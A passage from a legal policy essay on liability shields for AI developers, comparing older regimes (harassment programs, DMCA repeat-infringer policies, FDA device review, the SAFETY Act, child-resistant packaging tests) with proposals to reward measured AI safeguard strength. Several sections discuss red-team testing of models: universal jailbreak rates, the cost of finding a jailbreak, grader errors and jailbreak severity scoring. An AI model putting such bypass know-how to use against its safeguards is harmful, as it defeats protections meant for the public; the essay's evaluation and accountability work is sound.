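Deference also seems to affect who wins. Using the same set of opinions, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to their procedures. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs more. Some of the deference may result from the decision rather than cause it, since judges write opinions to justify their decisions. A judge who already believes the employer's account has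 good reason to mention its grievance procedure and little reason to examine it closely.

Nearly all of these opinions predate the 1998 rulings, so they cannot show what the harassment defense changed. Judges deferred less in hostile work environment cases, which the defense covers, than in cases that depended on an employer's motives. Similar deference is a risk in AI law even if no legislature passes a shield. A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim might treat a refusal as reasonable care simply because every developer has one.

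It is hard to tell whether the procedures reduced harassment. In surveys of federal employees, 42 percent of women reported harassment in both 1980 and 1987, and 44 percent did in 1994. Three quarters of the workforce had received training by 1987. But training can teach people to recognize harassment, which would raise the number who report it even if harassment declined.

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) got around this problem by counting women managers. Harassment often causes women to quit, so a program that reduces it should leave a company with more women in management. They combined a survey of 805 private employers with annual government data on those employers' workforces from 1971 to 2002, and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program. They controlled for lasting differences between workplaces, other personnel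 policies, and trends in each state and industry.

The results depended on the program and on how many women were already managers. The table compares the quarter of observations with the lowest share of women managers (under 6.7 percent) and the quarter with the highest (over 37.5 percent).

| Program | Fewest women managers | Most women managers |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management | More Hispanic women; weak evidence of fewer white women |
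| Training for managers | 16% more white women | 14 to 16% more Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women |
| Training for all employees | No increase | Fewer white women |

Training for managers was the most successful program. It teaches them to notice signs of harassment and step in, so it treats them as allies of the victims. Training for all employees usually lists forbidden behavior, which implies that the trainees are potential offenders. In earlier laboratory studies, men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after this kind of training. Grievance procedures can backfire because women who complain often face retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, 66 percent of those who had filed complaints reported retaliation.

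A court that credited "training" would therefore reward both a program that seems to help women and one that seems to drive some of them out. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book on such programs, argues that many of them are largely symbolic. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about the book, discusses when symbolic structures might still be effective. Dobbin and Kalev's results suggest that this depends partly on who runs them, since women managers are more likely to believe complaints.

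Dobbin and Kalev's measure is indirect, and companies did not adopt these programs at random. If a company set up a grievance procedure after a scandal, the scandal might have driven women away. The study also cannot show that the 1998 rulings led companies to adopt weak programs, because by then 95 percent of companies already had grievance procedures and 74 percent had training. The rulings may have reduced the pressure to replace programs that did not work, but Dobbin and Kalev did not test this.

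The comparison with AI is also imperfect because harassment programs work through people's reactions to them, which can include retaliation against the person who reports a problem. An AI model's refusal does not lead to such retaliation. The more useful lesson is that courts gave credit for procedures whose effects neither judges nor employers had measured.

### Copyright and repeat infringers

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) offers internet providers a safe harbor from liability for their customers' copyright infringement. To qualify, a provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. BMG, a music publisher, sued the internet provider Cox in 2014 over songs its subscribers had shared. Cox claimed the safe harbor, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *BMG Rights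 Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018).

Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. It ignored the first notice about a subscriber and sent a warning email for each of the next six. From the eighth notice on, it restricted or suspended service until the subscriber clicked an acknowledgment or called a technician. It considered termination only after the thirteenth notice, and it reset the count every six months. It also deleted millions of notices from the company BMG had hired to detect infringement, without reading them, because they contained settlement offers.

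Cox's internal emails showed that it routinely reactivated subscribers who reached the end of this process and were terminated. The executive in charge told an employee that once Cox had terminated a customer, "we have fulfilled the obligation of the DMCA safe harbor" and could start over. Another email described the practice as "DMCA = reactivate." In September 2012 Cox stopped routinely reactivating customers, but it also cut terminations from an average of 15.5 a month to fewer than one. In one case, a manager gave a subscriber another last chance after noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

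From September 2012 to October 2014, Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions to alleged infringers. It terminated 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had failed to pay their bills or used too much bandwidth (which led to termination after three strikes). The number of warnings is as weak a sign of protection as OpenAI's refusal count in the Tumbler Ridge case.

The Fourth Circuit held that a provider can't earn the safe harbor by terminating customers as a "symbolic gesture" and then reactivating them. It put the burden of proof on Cox, which could not produce a single case in which it had followed through after a final warning. But the court also threw out BMG's $25 million jury award and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had explained the rules on intent incorrectly.

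The decision is less demanding than it seems. Bridy (2018), in *A Mixed Result for Cox in the Fourth Circuit*, points out that Cox lost because of how it carried out its policy, and that the court found no fault with allowing thirteen strikes. Bridy welcomed this flexibility because losing internet access is a severe punishment when so much of life is online. But the flexibility leaves the same weakness as in SB 3444 and Utah's chatbot defense, because the company decides how much to promise.

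Cox is also only one company, and its emails became public because BMG sued it, so the case cannot show how common such behavior was. An internet provider knows little about what its customers are doing. Cox could link a notice to an account but could not tell which person in a household or coffee shop had downloaded a song. An AI developer can usually examine the request and block the answer, so it has less excuse for a weak safeguard.

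### What the Supreme Court left of the safe harbor

Sony and other music companies brought a similar suit against Cox, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. Cox could not use the safe harbor this time either, because the BMG decision had ruled it out for the relevant period. In March 2026, the Supreme Court freed Cox from liability on different grounds in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing is not enough.

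The music companies objected that this rule would leave the safe harbor with no effect, and Cox's lawyer conceded this at oral argument. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and does not itself make providers liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but wrote that the new rule makes the safe harbor obsolete and leaves Cox free to abandon its policy on infringement.

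Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, by contrast, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA's rules for extra protection. That is plausible for websites that store what their users post, since they may face other copyright claims. For a company that only supplies an internet connection, Sotomayor seems closer to the truth. Cox now expects to pay almost nothing for its customers' infringement, so a safe harbor can hardly influence what it does. If internet providers drop their termination policies over the next few years, that would be strong evidence that they had adopted them mainly for legal protection.

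The ruling is about copyright law, so it does not decide whether AI developers are negligent when users misuse their models. But it suggests that the order in which the law develops matters. If courts first decided that developers aren't liable for misuse, developers would not need a shield against such claims, and even its demanding conditions would have no effect.

The majority also gave Cox's precautions some credit outside the safe harbor. It cited the warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that Cox had discouraged infringement, and did not ask how often Cox had followed through. An AI developer could similarly cite its model's refusals to argue that it never wanted anyone to misuse the model. This argument would matter most where a plaintiff has to prove intent or recklessness, and less in an ordinary negligence case.

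Sony and Cox also disagreed about whether Cox's system had worked. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that copyright owners identified. Both could be right, because most people may stop after a warning or two, while the few who continue are the repeat infringers that Congress had in mind. Similarly, most people may give up after an AI refuses once or twice, while the few who keep trying are the ones the safeguard is meant to stop.

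### What predicts empty compliance

Cox had the strongest motive to comply only on paper, because it lost a paying customer each time it really terminated an account. AI developers face a milder version of this conflict. A stricter classifier annoys customers by blocking some harmless requests, and closing an account ends its subscription fees. Developers may therefore be most tempted to comply only on paper where dangerous users are hard to tell apart from profitable ones, as in biology and cybersecurity.

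Hospitals had no comparable reason to want weak protection. They installed the software that the law rewarded, but publicized breaches did not fall, probably partly because the exemption rewarded a single precaution, while about a fifth of medical breaches involved fraud, often by insiders. A shield for refusals would have the same problem if the main danger came from people who reword their requests.

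Broad legal categories make this worse because they group effective precautions with ineffective ones. "Encryption" covers an encrypted laptop with its password attached, and "training" covers programs with opposite effects. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, "safeguard" would have covered both a classifier that stopped nearly all of the search attacker's requests and a refusal instruction that had no effect on them.

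Lawmakers and judges in the older regimes had some excuse for crediting visible precautions, because results were hard to measure. Miller and Tucker needed four years of data on thousands of hospitals, which included only about 330 breaches. Dobbin and Kalev had to infer changes in harassment from the number of women managers. AI safeguards are much easier to test, as FAR.AI's inexpensive attacks on commercial models showed. Researchers studying hospitals had to wait for breaches to happen, but testers can run the same attacks on an AI model after every update.

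But AI safeguards can also become outdated much faster than encryption. A jailbreak that someone posts online may work for everyone until the developer blocks it, whereas stealing one encrypted laptop does not make the next one easier to read. A safeguard that deserved credit at release may therefore deserve very little six months later. This is a particular problem for conditions that apply only before release, like the one in SB 3444.

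Cheap tests also don't help a judge who never sees the results. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most often when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could directly observe. The strength of a refusal is observable, but the neighbor in the hospital has far less money than the developer and no access to its records. If she cannot pay an expert to attack the model, the judge may have little evidence beyond the developer's written policy and the log of the first exchange.

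## Older rules that credited tested performance

A judge has more evidence to rely on when a regulator has already required proof that a product works. American law protects makers of high-risk medical devices from many lawsuits if the devices pass a long federal review. It also limits the liability of companies that sell antiterrorism technology if they persuade the Department of Homeland Security that the technology qualifies. Medicine bottles have to pass a test in which small children try to open them, but passing only allows a company to sell the product and does not shield the company from lawsuits.

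### Two routes to market for medical devices

Until 1976, companies could sell medical devices without federal review. Congress changed the law that year after several products injured patients, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and some deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III, the riskiest. The maker of a new Class III device must normally give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

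For this review, called premarket approval, the company submits every study of the device that it knows or should know about, a full description of the parts and manufacturing process, and the proposed label. The FDA can ask for more data or consult outside experts. It spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The agency weighs benefits against risks, so it can approve a dangerous device for patients who have no better option. It once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children using it survived.

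Most medical devices reach the market without full review. The FDA can clear a device in an average of 20 hours if the company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that never needed full review. Congress allowed this so that makers of older devices would not have the market to themselves while newer ones waited for approval. But it became the usual route even for high-risk products, and nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced between 1976 and 1983 were cleared this way. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent and gave full approval to 32.

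The route also affects whether an injured patient can sue. The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, which lawyers call preemption. In *Lohr*, Medtronic had told the FDA in 1982 that its new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, was equivalent to older ones. The FDA agreed within two months but warned that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987 and needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. The Court let her sue because the FDA had compared the lead with older products but had never decided whether it was safe.

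Twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to protect the maker of a device that had passed the full review. A doctor had put a Medtronic balloon catheter into Charles Riegel's heavily calcified artery, despite a warning on the label against such use, and inflated it past its pressure limit. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Court held that full approval sets federal requirements for that particular device, and that a jury verdict against its design or label would add a state requirement on top of those. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design.

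Together, the two rulings in effect make the shield conditional on performance, since a company gets it by submitting to 1,200 hours of review but not by submitting to 20. Illinois SB 3444 was more generous because it would have let a developer skip the evaluation of some new models and keep its protection.

### How manufacturers responded

A company that can choose its route will prefer full approval if the extra cost is less than the damages it expects to avoid. If the longer review costs $2 million more, the company gains by choosing it for a device likely to bring $5 million in damages, but not for one likely to bring $500,000. *Riegel* should therefore have had the most effect on risky products.

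Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found this pattern in full approvals, which rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones after the *Riegel* ruling. An earlier version by McMichael and Gentry (2019) describes the change as an increase in applications. Applications are better evidence of how companies responded, because companies decide whether to apply, while approvals also depend on how strict the FDA is. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which fits the idea that the ruling shifted liability onto them. The RISE Act might similarly shift liability onto professionals who rely on AI.

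This is some of the best evidence that companies respond to the conditions for getting a liability shield, which in this case included a serious review. But the increase may have come from companies putting devices through a stricter review to gain protection, which would be good for patients, or from companies bringing riskier devices to market because they no longer expected to pay for the injuries. A count of approvals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

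Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, defended the shield by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* provides some support for this concern. It found that innovation in implants fell sharply after a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's safe harbor is meant to solve this problem, but it is less clear that Congress had it in mind. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, wrote that nothing in the law's history suggested that Congress thought lawsuits were holding back new devices.

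### Defects that appear after approval

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, objected that the remaining lawsuits do not help someone whose device met every FDA requirement but was still unsafe. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough review may miss problems, and that blocking all such claims would remove "a significant layer of consumer protection." By 2008 the agency had reversed its position and supported Medtronic's reading of the law.

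Lohr's pacemaker failed eight years after the FDA cleared its lead, and she alleged that Medtronic had known of earlier failures and had not properly warned patients or doctors. A plaintiff whose case goes forward can demand internal records that may show what the company knew, which is how BMG obtained Cox's emails. Under *Riegel*, a court would dismiss many such claims about a fully approved device before the plaintiff could get those records. Lohr's lead had taken the shortcut, so its failure does not show that defects often survive the full review.

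The FDA continues to monitor devices after approval. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and they need permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The agency can withdraw an approval, and must do so if it finds the device unsafe when used as the label directs. This system relies on companies to report problems and on the agency to act. *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks* cites a 2019 opinion article in *The New York Times* that blamed many device accidents partly on "skimpy post-market surveillance." If that is right, the loss of lawsuits matters more. Defects that stayed hidden because of *Riegel* are hard to count, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

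### The SAFETY Act

Companies that make bomb detectors or guard stadiums could face enormous claims after a terrorist attack. Congress passed the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, known as the SAFETY Act, to keep these companies from leaving the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides which products and services the act protects.

The law gives DHS a list of criteria but sets no pass mark. One criterion is "prior United States Government use or demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness." Others are that the technology is ready for immediate use and that the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability. DHS can also consider a finding by a federal, state or local official that the technology suits its purpose, according to a procurement rule in the Federal Register (2009). Some of this evidence, such as earlier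 government use, is weak evidence of performance, because an agency may have used a detector for years without anyone trying to get a bomb past it.

The lower of the two levels of protection, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. If DHS required $50 million of insurance and an attack caused $1 billion of harm, the seller would owe at most $50 million. Designations usually last five years, and the seller can renew them. DHS also grants designations, typically for three years, to promising technologies still in testing. This may help a seller gather evidence from real use, but it protects the seller before anyone knows whether the technology works.

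For certification, the higher level, DHS must find that the technology will "perform as intended," meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification* (2009). The seller can then use a defense normally reserved for government contractors. FindLaw's *The SAFETY Act of 2002* explains that a plaintiff would essentially have to prove that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful disregard when applying. If a certified detector missed a bomb, the victims' case would depend on what the company told DHS years earlier. Sellers therefore have good reason to be honest in their applications, but the defense gives them little reason to fix a weakness they discover later. The seller also writes the specifications, so they could be as modest as the policies that suppliers write for Utah's chatbot defense.

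DHS still grants these protections for a wide range of technology. In July 2026, Titan HST (2026) announced a designation for a two-way emergency communication system. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) reported that several professional football and baseball stadiums have designations.

Courts have had little chance to examine the scheme. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, said its first test came 15 years after Congress passed it. In October 2017, a gunman fired on a music festival in Las Vegas. The hotel company MGM had hired a certified security contractor for the event, and in 2018 it sued survivors, asking federal courts to declare that the contractor's protection extended to MGM. Finch thought MGM's claim was wrong.

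MGM argued that the law covers acts of "mass violence" and that DHS does not have to declare an attack terrorism first. DHS responded on its website that the Secretary of Homeland Security has the authority to decide this, Faegre Drinker (2018) reported. A panel of federal judges later refused MGM's request to combine the many lawsuits, according to Napolin Law's *Las Vegas Shooting Victims Lawyers Argue Case in Federal Court*. These disputes were about whom the law protects and when, so they are not evidence of whether DHS can tell effective security from ineffective security.

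Such evidence will always be scarce, because the protections apply only after an act of terrorism. SB 3444, which covered only rare disasters, would have had the same problem. When a safeguard is almost never used, a regulator has to learn about its weaknesses from tests.

### Testing bottle caps on children

Federal rules on child-resistant packaging rely on such a test. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 applies to most prescription drugs and many household chemicals. It calls for packages that are "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time but not difficult for ordinary adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the law, may not prescribe a design, so companies can use any package that passes the test.

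*Poison Prevention Packaging*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. A tester sits with two children aged about three and a half to four in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child the same closed package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children have five minutes, during which they may bang the package on the floor, talk about it and watch each other. The tester then opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes.

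At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten minutes. The test starts with 50 children. A package passes at once if no more than 3 children open it in the first five minutes and no more than 5 open it in all. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more open it in all. Otherwise, the testers add groups of 50, up to a total of 200 children. This keeps the test small when the result is clear, without letting many bad packages through. If a fifth of all children could open a package within five minutes, the chance that 3 or fewer of the first 50 would do so is about 0.6 percent, assuming the children's results are independent.

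The rules also require a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70, because a bottle that nobody could open would get a perfect score in the test with children. Each adult has five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90 percent must succeed both times. People who fail the first part and cannot manage ordinary caps either are excluded, so the test mainly measures the difficulty that child resistance adds, but it leaves out some of the people who have the most trouble opening their medicine. For them, companies may sell one size in an ordinary package, labeled as being for households without young children.

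The most ingenious part of the procedure deals with caps that look closed but may not be. The testers give the packages that adults have closed to a new group of children. Let F be the number of adults, out of 100, who fail to open or close the package, R the number of packages that seem properly closed, and K the number of these that children then open. If K is more than a fifth of R, the adult score is

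100 − F − (K − 0.2R)

Suppose 4 adults fail and children open 25 of the other 96 packages. A fifth of 96 is 19.2, so the excess is 5.8 and the score is 90.2, just enough to pass. If the children open 30, the score is 85.2 and the package fails. The company therefore loses points when ordinary users can't keep the protection working.

### Whether the caps saved lives

Gregory Rodgers, an economic researcher at the CPSC, credited child-resistant packaging with a 45 percent decrease in the number of young children who died each year from swallowing prescription drugs. He estimated that it had saved about 460 lives since 1974, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). Rodgers worked for the agency that runs the program, but other research also supports a benefit. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of how long children take to open vials, cites a systematic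 review that associated the packaging with lower child mortality.

The economist Kip Viscusi reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985). He found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributed this partly to parents who left caps off or became less careful because they felt safe. Miller and Tucker suspected that hospital employees with encrypted laptops also became less careful.

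Both findings can be true, because Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi looked at poisonings. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, explains that the caps mainly slow children down, which gives adults time to step in. A child who has swallowed two pills when a parent arrives still counts as a poisoning but is more likely to survive than one who has swallowed twenty. Viscusi's explanation, that people became careless, is plausible, though it would be surprising if carelessness had canceled out the whole benefit. In a survey of poisonings published by the CDC, someone had not closed the cap properly in 18 percent of cases, and in 25 percent the medicine was in a different container.

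Some of the evidence against the caps is weaker than it looks. The review also reports that more than half of child poisonings involve medicine in packaging that meets the standard, but this would be true even if the packaging worked very well, as long as nearly all medicine came in it. If 90 percent of medicines had safety caps and the caps halved the risk, about 82 percent of poisonings would still involve a capped bottle. Pharmacy Times (2007) describes a news investigation in which children aged 3 to 8 easily opened containers that appeared to meet the standard, but many of those children were older than the ones the caps are supposed to stop.

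The CPSC did respond to adults' dislike of the caps by changing its test. A rule in the Federal Register (1995) replaced the original test adults, who were 18 to 45 years old, with the older group for most packages, because the agency expected people to use the caps more if they were easier to handle. Ease of use therefore affected safety as well as convenience. Over-refusal may also reduce safety if it leads users to switch to a less protected model, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would.

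### Testers, adversaries and later checks

| | Medical devices with full approval | SAFETY Act technology | Child-resistant packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing | Protection from many state claims | Capped liability; a further defense if certified | Permission to sell; no shield |
| Who tests | Manufacturer runs studies; FDA reviews them | Seller supplies evidence; DHS decides | Company or a testing agency; CPSC also tests |
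| Adversary in the test | None; the FDA assumes use as labeled | No standard attack | Real children, who also see a demonstration |
| Pass mark | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | No number | 85 and 80 percent of children; 90 percent of adults |
| Later checks | Injury reports; approval of changes; possible withdrawal | Renewal, usually after five years | Packaging must keep working through normal use |

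None of these regimes relies on the government to do all the testing. The FDA makes up for this with a long review, and the CPSC with a detailed script that leaves companies little room to choose an easy test. The script limits how many children any one tester can test. This kind of detail would matter for AI because, as Nguyen and colleagues found, the choice of grader alone can drastically change a result.

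The packaging test has the most realistic adversary, because it tests the caps on the kind of people they have to stop. The demonstration also shows how much protection is left once someone has seen how to open the package, which a test of plain requests to a chatbot cannot do. Device reviews are a poor model for AI safeguards because the FDA judges a device under the conditions on its label, while people who misuse AI ignore the terms of use.

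Even so, children are easier to guard against than jailbreakers, because they don't post their methods online. A child-resistant cap that passed testing ten years ago will probably still work today. Terrorists do learn from one another, which makes a five-year designation harder to justify. The device rules offer the best protection against changes in the product, because the manufacturer needs new approval before changing anything that affects safety. But that would not be enough for a chatbot, since a new jailbreak can weaken its safeguards even if the developer changes nothing.

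## Ways to make effectiveness the legal test

Testers must be able to repeat a legal test of AI safeguards whenever attackers learn something new. A legislature could set a fixed minimum standard, give developers more protection from liability the harder their safeguards are to bypass, let private bodies issue certificates, or rely on audits. It could also offer no shield and leave developers liable for the harm their models cause.

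### A fixed minimum

FAR.AI's existing Minimal Standard could serve as a legal minimum. Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to say how secure a frontier model should be, but much easier to set a minimum based on defenses already in common use. FAR.AI runs the tests itself and plans to repeat them as companies release new flagship models. The standard has no legal force. It also sets no limit on blocking harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass.

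Evidence that a product failed the standard would be more useful in court than evidence that it passed. If a product fails, a plaintiff can argue that the developer ignored defenses its competitors had already described publicly. Shielding products that pass from liability would be riskier, because the standard covers only attacks prepared in advance, not those that adapt to the product's replies. Shavell's model also suggests that a minimum standard works best when firms that meet it can still be held liable.

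Even for prepared attacks, a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose that a tester tries n random attacks and finds no universal jailbreaks. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a measured rate, contains every true rate p that satisfies

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²)

With FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, the limit is about 0.38 percent. A product with a perfect score could still have 38 universal jailbreaks in every 10,000 attacks, or more than 380,000 in FAR.AI's pool of over 100 million. The limit is slightly higher than the 0.3 percent calculated earlier because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,840 attacks.

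In biology, FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the harmful answers that people identified. If those misses were random, an attack that worked every time would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. The misses are probably not random, since the graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. A court would still want more accurate graders, or a lower threshold to allow for their errors.

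Passing the test is evidence of care, because a careless developer's product would be unlikely to withstand 1,000 attacks drawn from a pool that broke two competitors' products. It does not prove that the product is safe from the other attacks in the pool or from an attacker who changes tactics after each reply.

### A presumption that grows with the cost of a bypass

A pass-or-fail test gives a developer no reason to improve a product that already passes, but a sliding scale could. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if finding a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs up to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. A legislature could make developers with weak safeguards prove they were careful, apply ordinary negligence law to those with moderate safeguards, and require clear and convincing evidence against those with strong ones. None of the bills discussed here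 takes this approach.

The main problem is that the dollar figure depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. A universal cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $581 if the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, but about $6,200 without that screening. Changing this assumption would move Gemini's rating from moderate to strong with no change to its safeguards.

A developer could also manipulate the figure, because the calculation starts with the price of each try. If it doubled the price of using the model, the measured cost of a jailbreak would double too. Falling prices would lower that cost and could push a well-protected product into the weak group. A statute should therefore count tries and hours of expert work instead of dollars, and specify the method of attack.

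The thresholds would also have to depend on the crime. A $5,000 cost might stop a teenager but not a ransomware gang that expects to make millions.

### How serious a bypass is

Neither the number of jailbreaks nor their cost shows how much harm they make possible. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

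- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attack takes. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. A method posted online scores higher than one that takes specialist knowledge.

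By these criteria, a product with 200 jailbreaks may be safer than a product with one. The 200 could all be variations on one trick that yields only textbook chemistry, while the single jailbreak could be posted on a public forum and give detailed help with weapons on the first try.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and adding them could mislead a court. If each of the four criteria is worth 0 to 3 points, a famous trick that gives no new capability but gets top marks on the other three scores 9. A narrow jailbreak that greatly speeds up expert attackers might score 3 for capability, 1 for breadth and 2 for each of the others, for a total of 8, which would rank it below the harmless trick. A better test would require a meaningful capability gain before the other scores count.

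Someone other than the developer should assign the scores, since a company whose safeguard has just failed will want low scores. Capability gain is especially easy to dispute. In the neighbor's case, the developer would say the recipe for the gas was already on the internet. The court should ask whether this user would have found it and made it work without the model's help.

### Certificates from private bodies

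Ball's 2025 proposal leaves the choice of test to private certifiers. A government commission would license them, and each certifier would write its own standards and audit its clients once a year. Certified developers would be protected from misuse claims unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license, and all of its clients would lose their protection. Ball expects this threat to keep developers away from lenient certifiers.

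Ball argues that the law protects other basic technologies in a similar way. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would make no sense to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. Since people use intelligence in everything they do, a developer could foresee almost any misuse of an AI model, so its liability would have no obvious limit. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

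The phone comparison is imperfect because a phone company cannot screen every call for fraud, while an AI developer can check each request before answering. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America. The newsletter Material Tech objected that California's version of the plan removes companies' main incentive to make AI safe before release. If so, safety would depend heavily on the certifiers. Ball deliberately gives them few rules about how to test, so a certificate could reflect thousands of adaptive attacks or a review of the developer's paperwork.

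The threat to revoke licenses may also be hard to carry out. If one certifier covered two of the largest developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license, because doing so would suddenly expose both developers to lawsuits, even if one had done nothing wrong. Ball offers weaker forms of legal protection, such as a safe harbor limited to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage, or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

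California considered a similar plan in SB 813. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described this protection as an affirmative defense. In October 2025, a co-founder of Fathom, the group backing the bill, said a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the 2025 proposal appeared.

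The final version of SB 813 passed on August 30, 2026, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The governor approved it on September 9 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the act, the state will set up a system for approving outside organizations that evaluate whether safeguards "perform as intended," according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. It is uncertain whether any of the liability protection survived. The SAFETY Act also uses the test of whether technology will "perform as intended." The phrase is weak in both laws because a developer might intend the technology to do very little.

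Other legislatures are trying parts of the idea. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license verification organizations, and Citizen Portal reports that a witness told Ohio lawmakers about a draft provision that would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court. Virginia ordered a study of such organizations in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), which also announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot program. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to create a market of independent verifiers, and Fathom welcomed the bill.

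### Protection tied to audits

An auditor can examine things that an outside attacker never sees, such as failed internal tests, incident records and classifier settings. In the neighbor's case, an auditor might find that the company's own testers had already bypassed the refusals with the same disguise.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level two, they have deeper access and examine more of the company's practices. At level four, they could rule out significant deception, but levels three and four are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level one for frontier developers in general and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A legislature could treat a level-one audit as ordinary evidence and reserve a presumption of reasonable care for companies that pass a level-two audit.

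*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise." The Illinois audits have this problem because they will check whether a developer followed its own framework, however weak. To prevent this, the paper recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. It sets no fixed number of attacks, so an auditor could still approve safeguards after very little testing.

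Current legislation, including the Illinois act, treats audits mainly as a duty rather than a way to earn protection. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require outside audits of large frontier developers. The Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality standards under the draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

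### Liability without a shield

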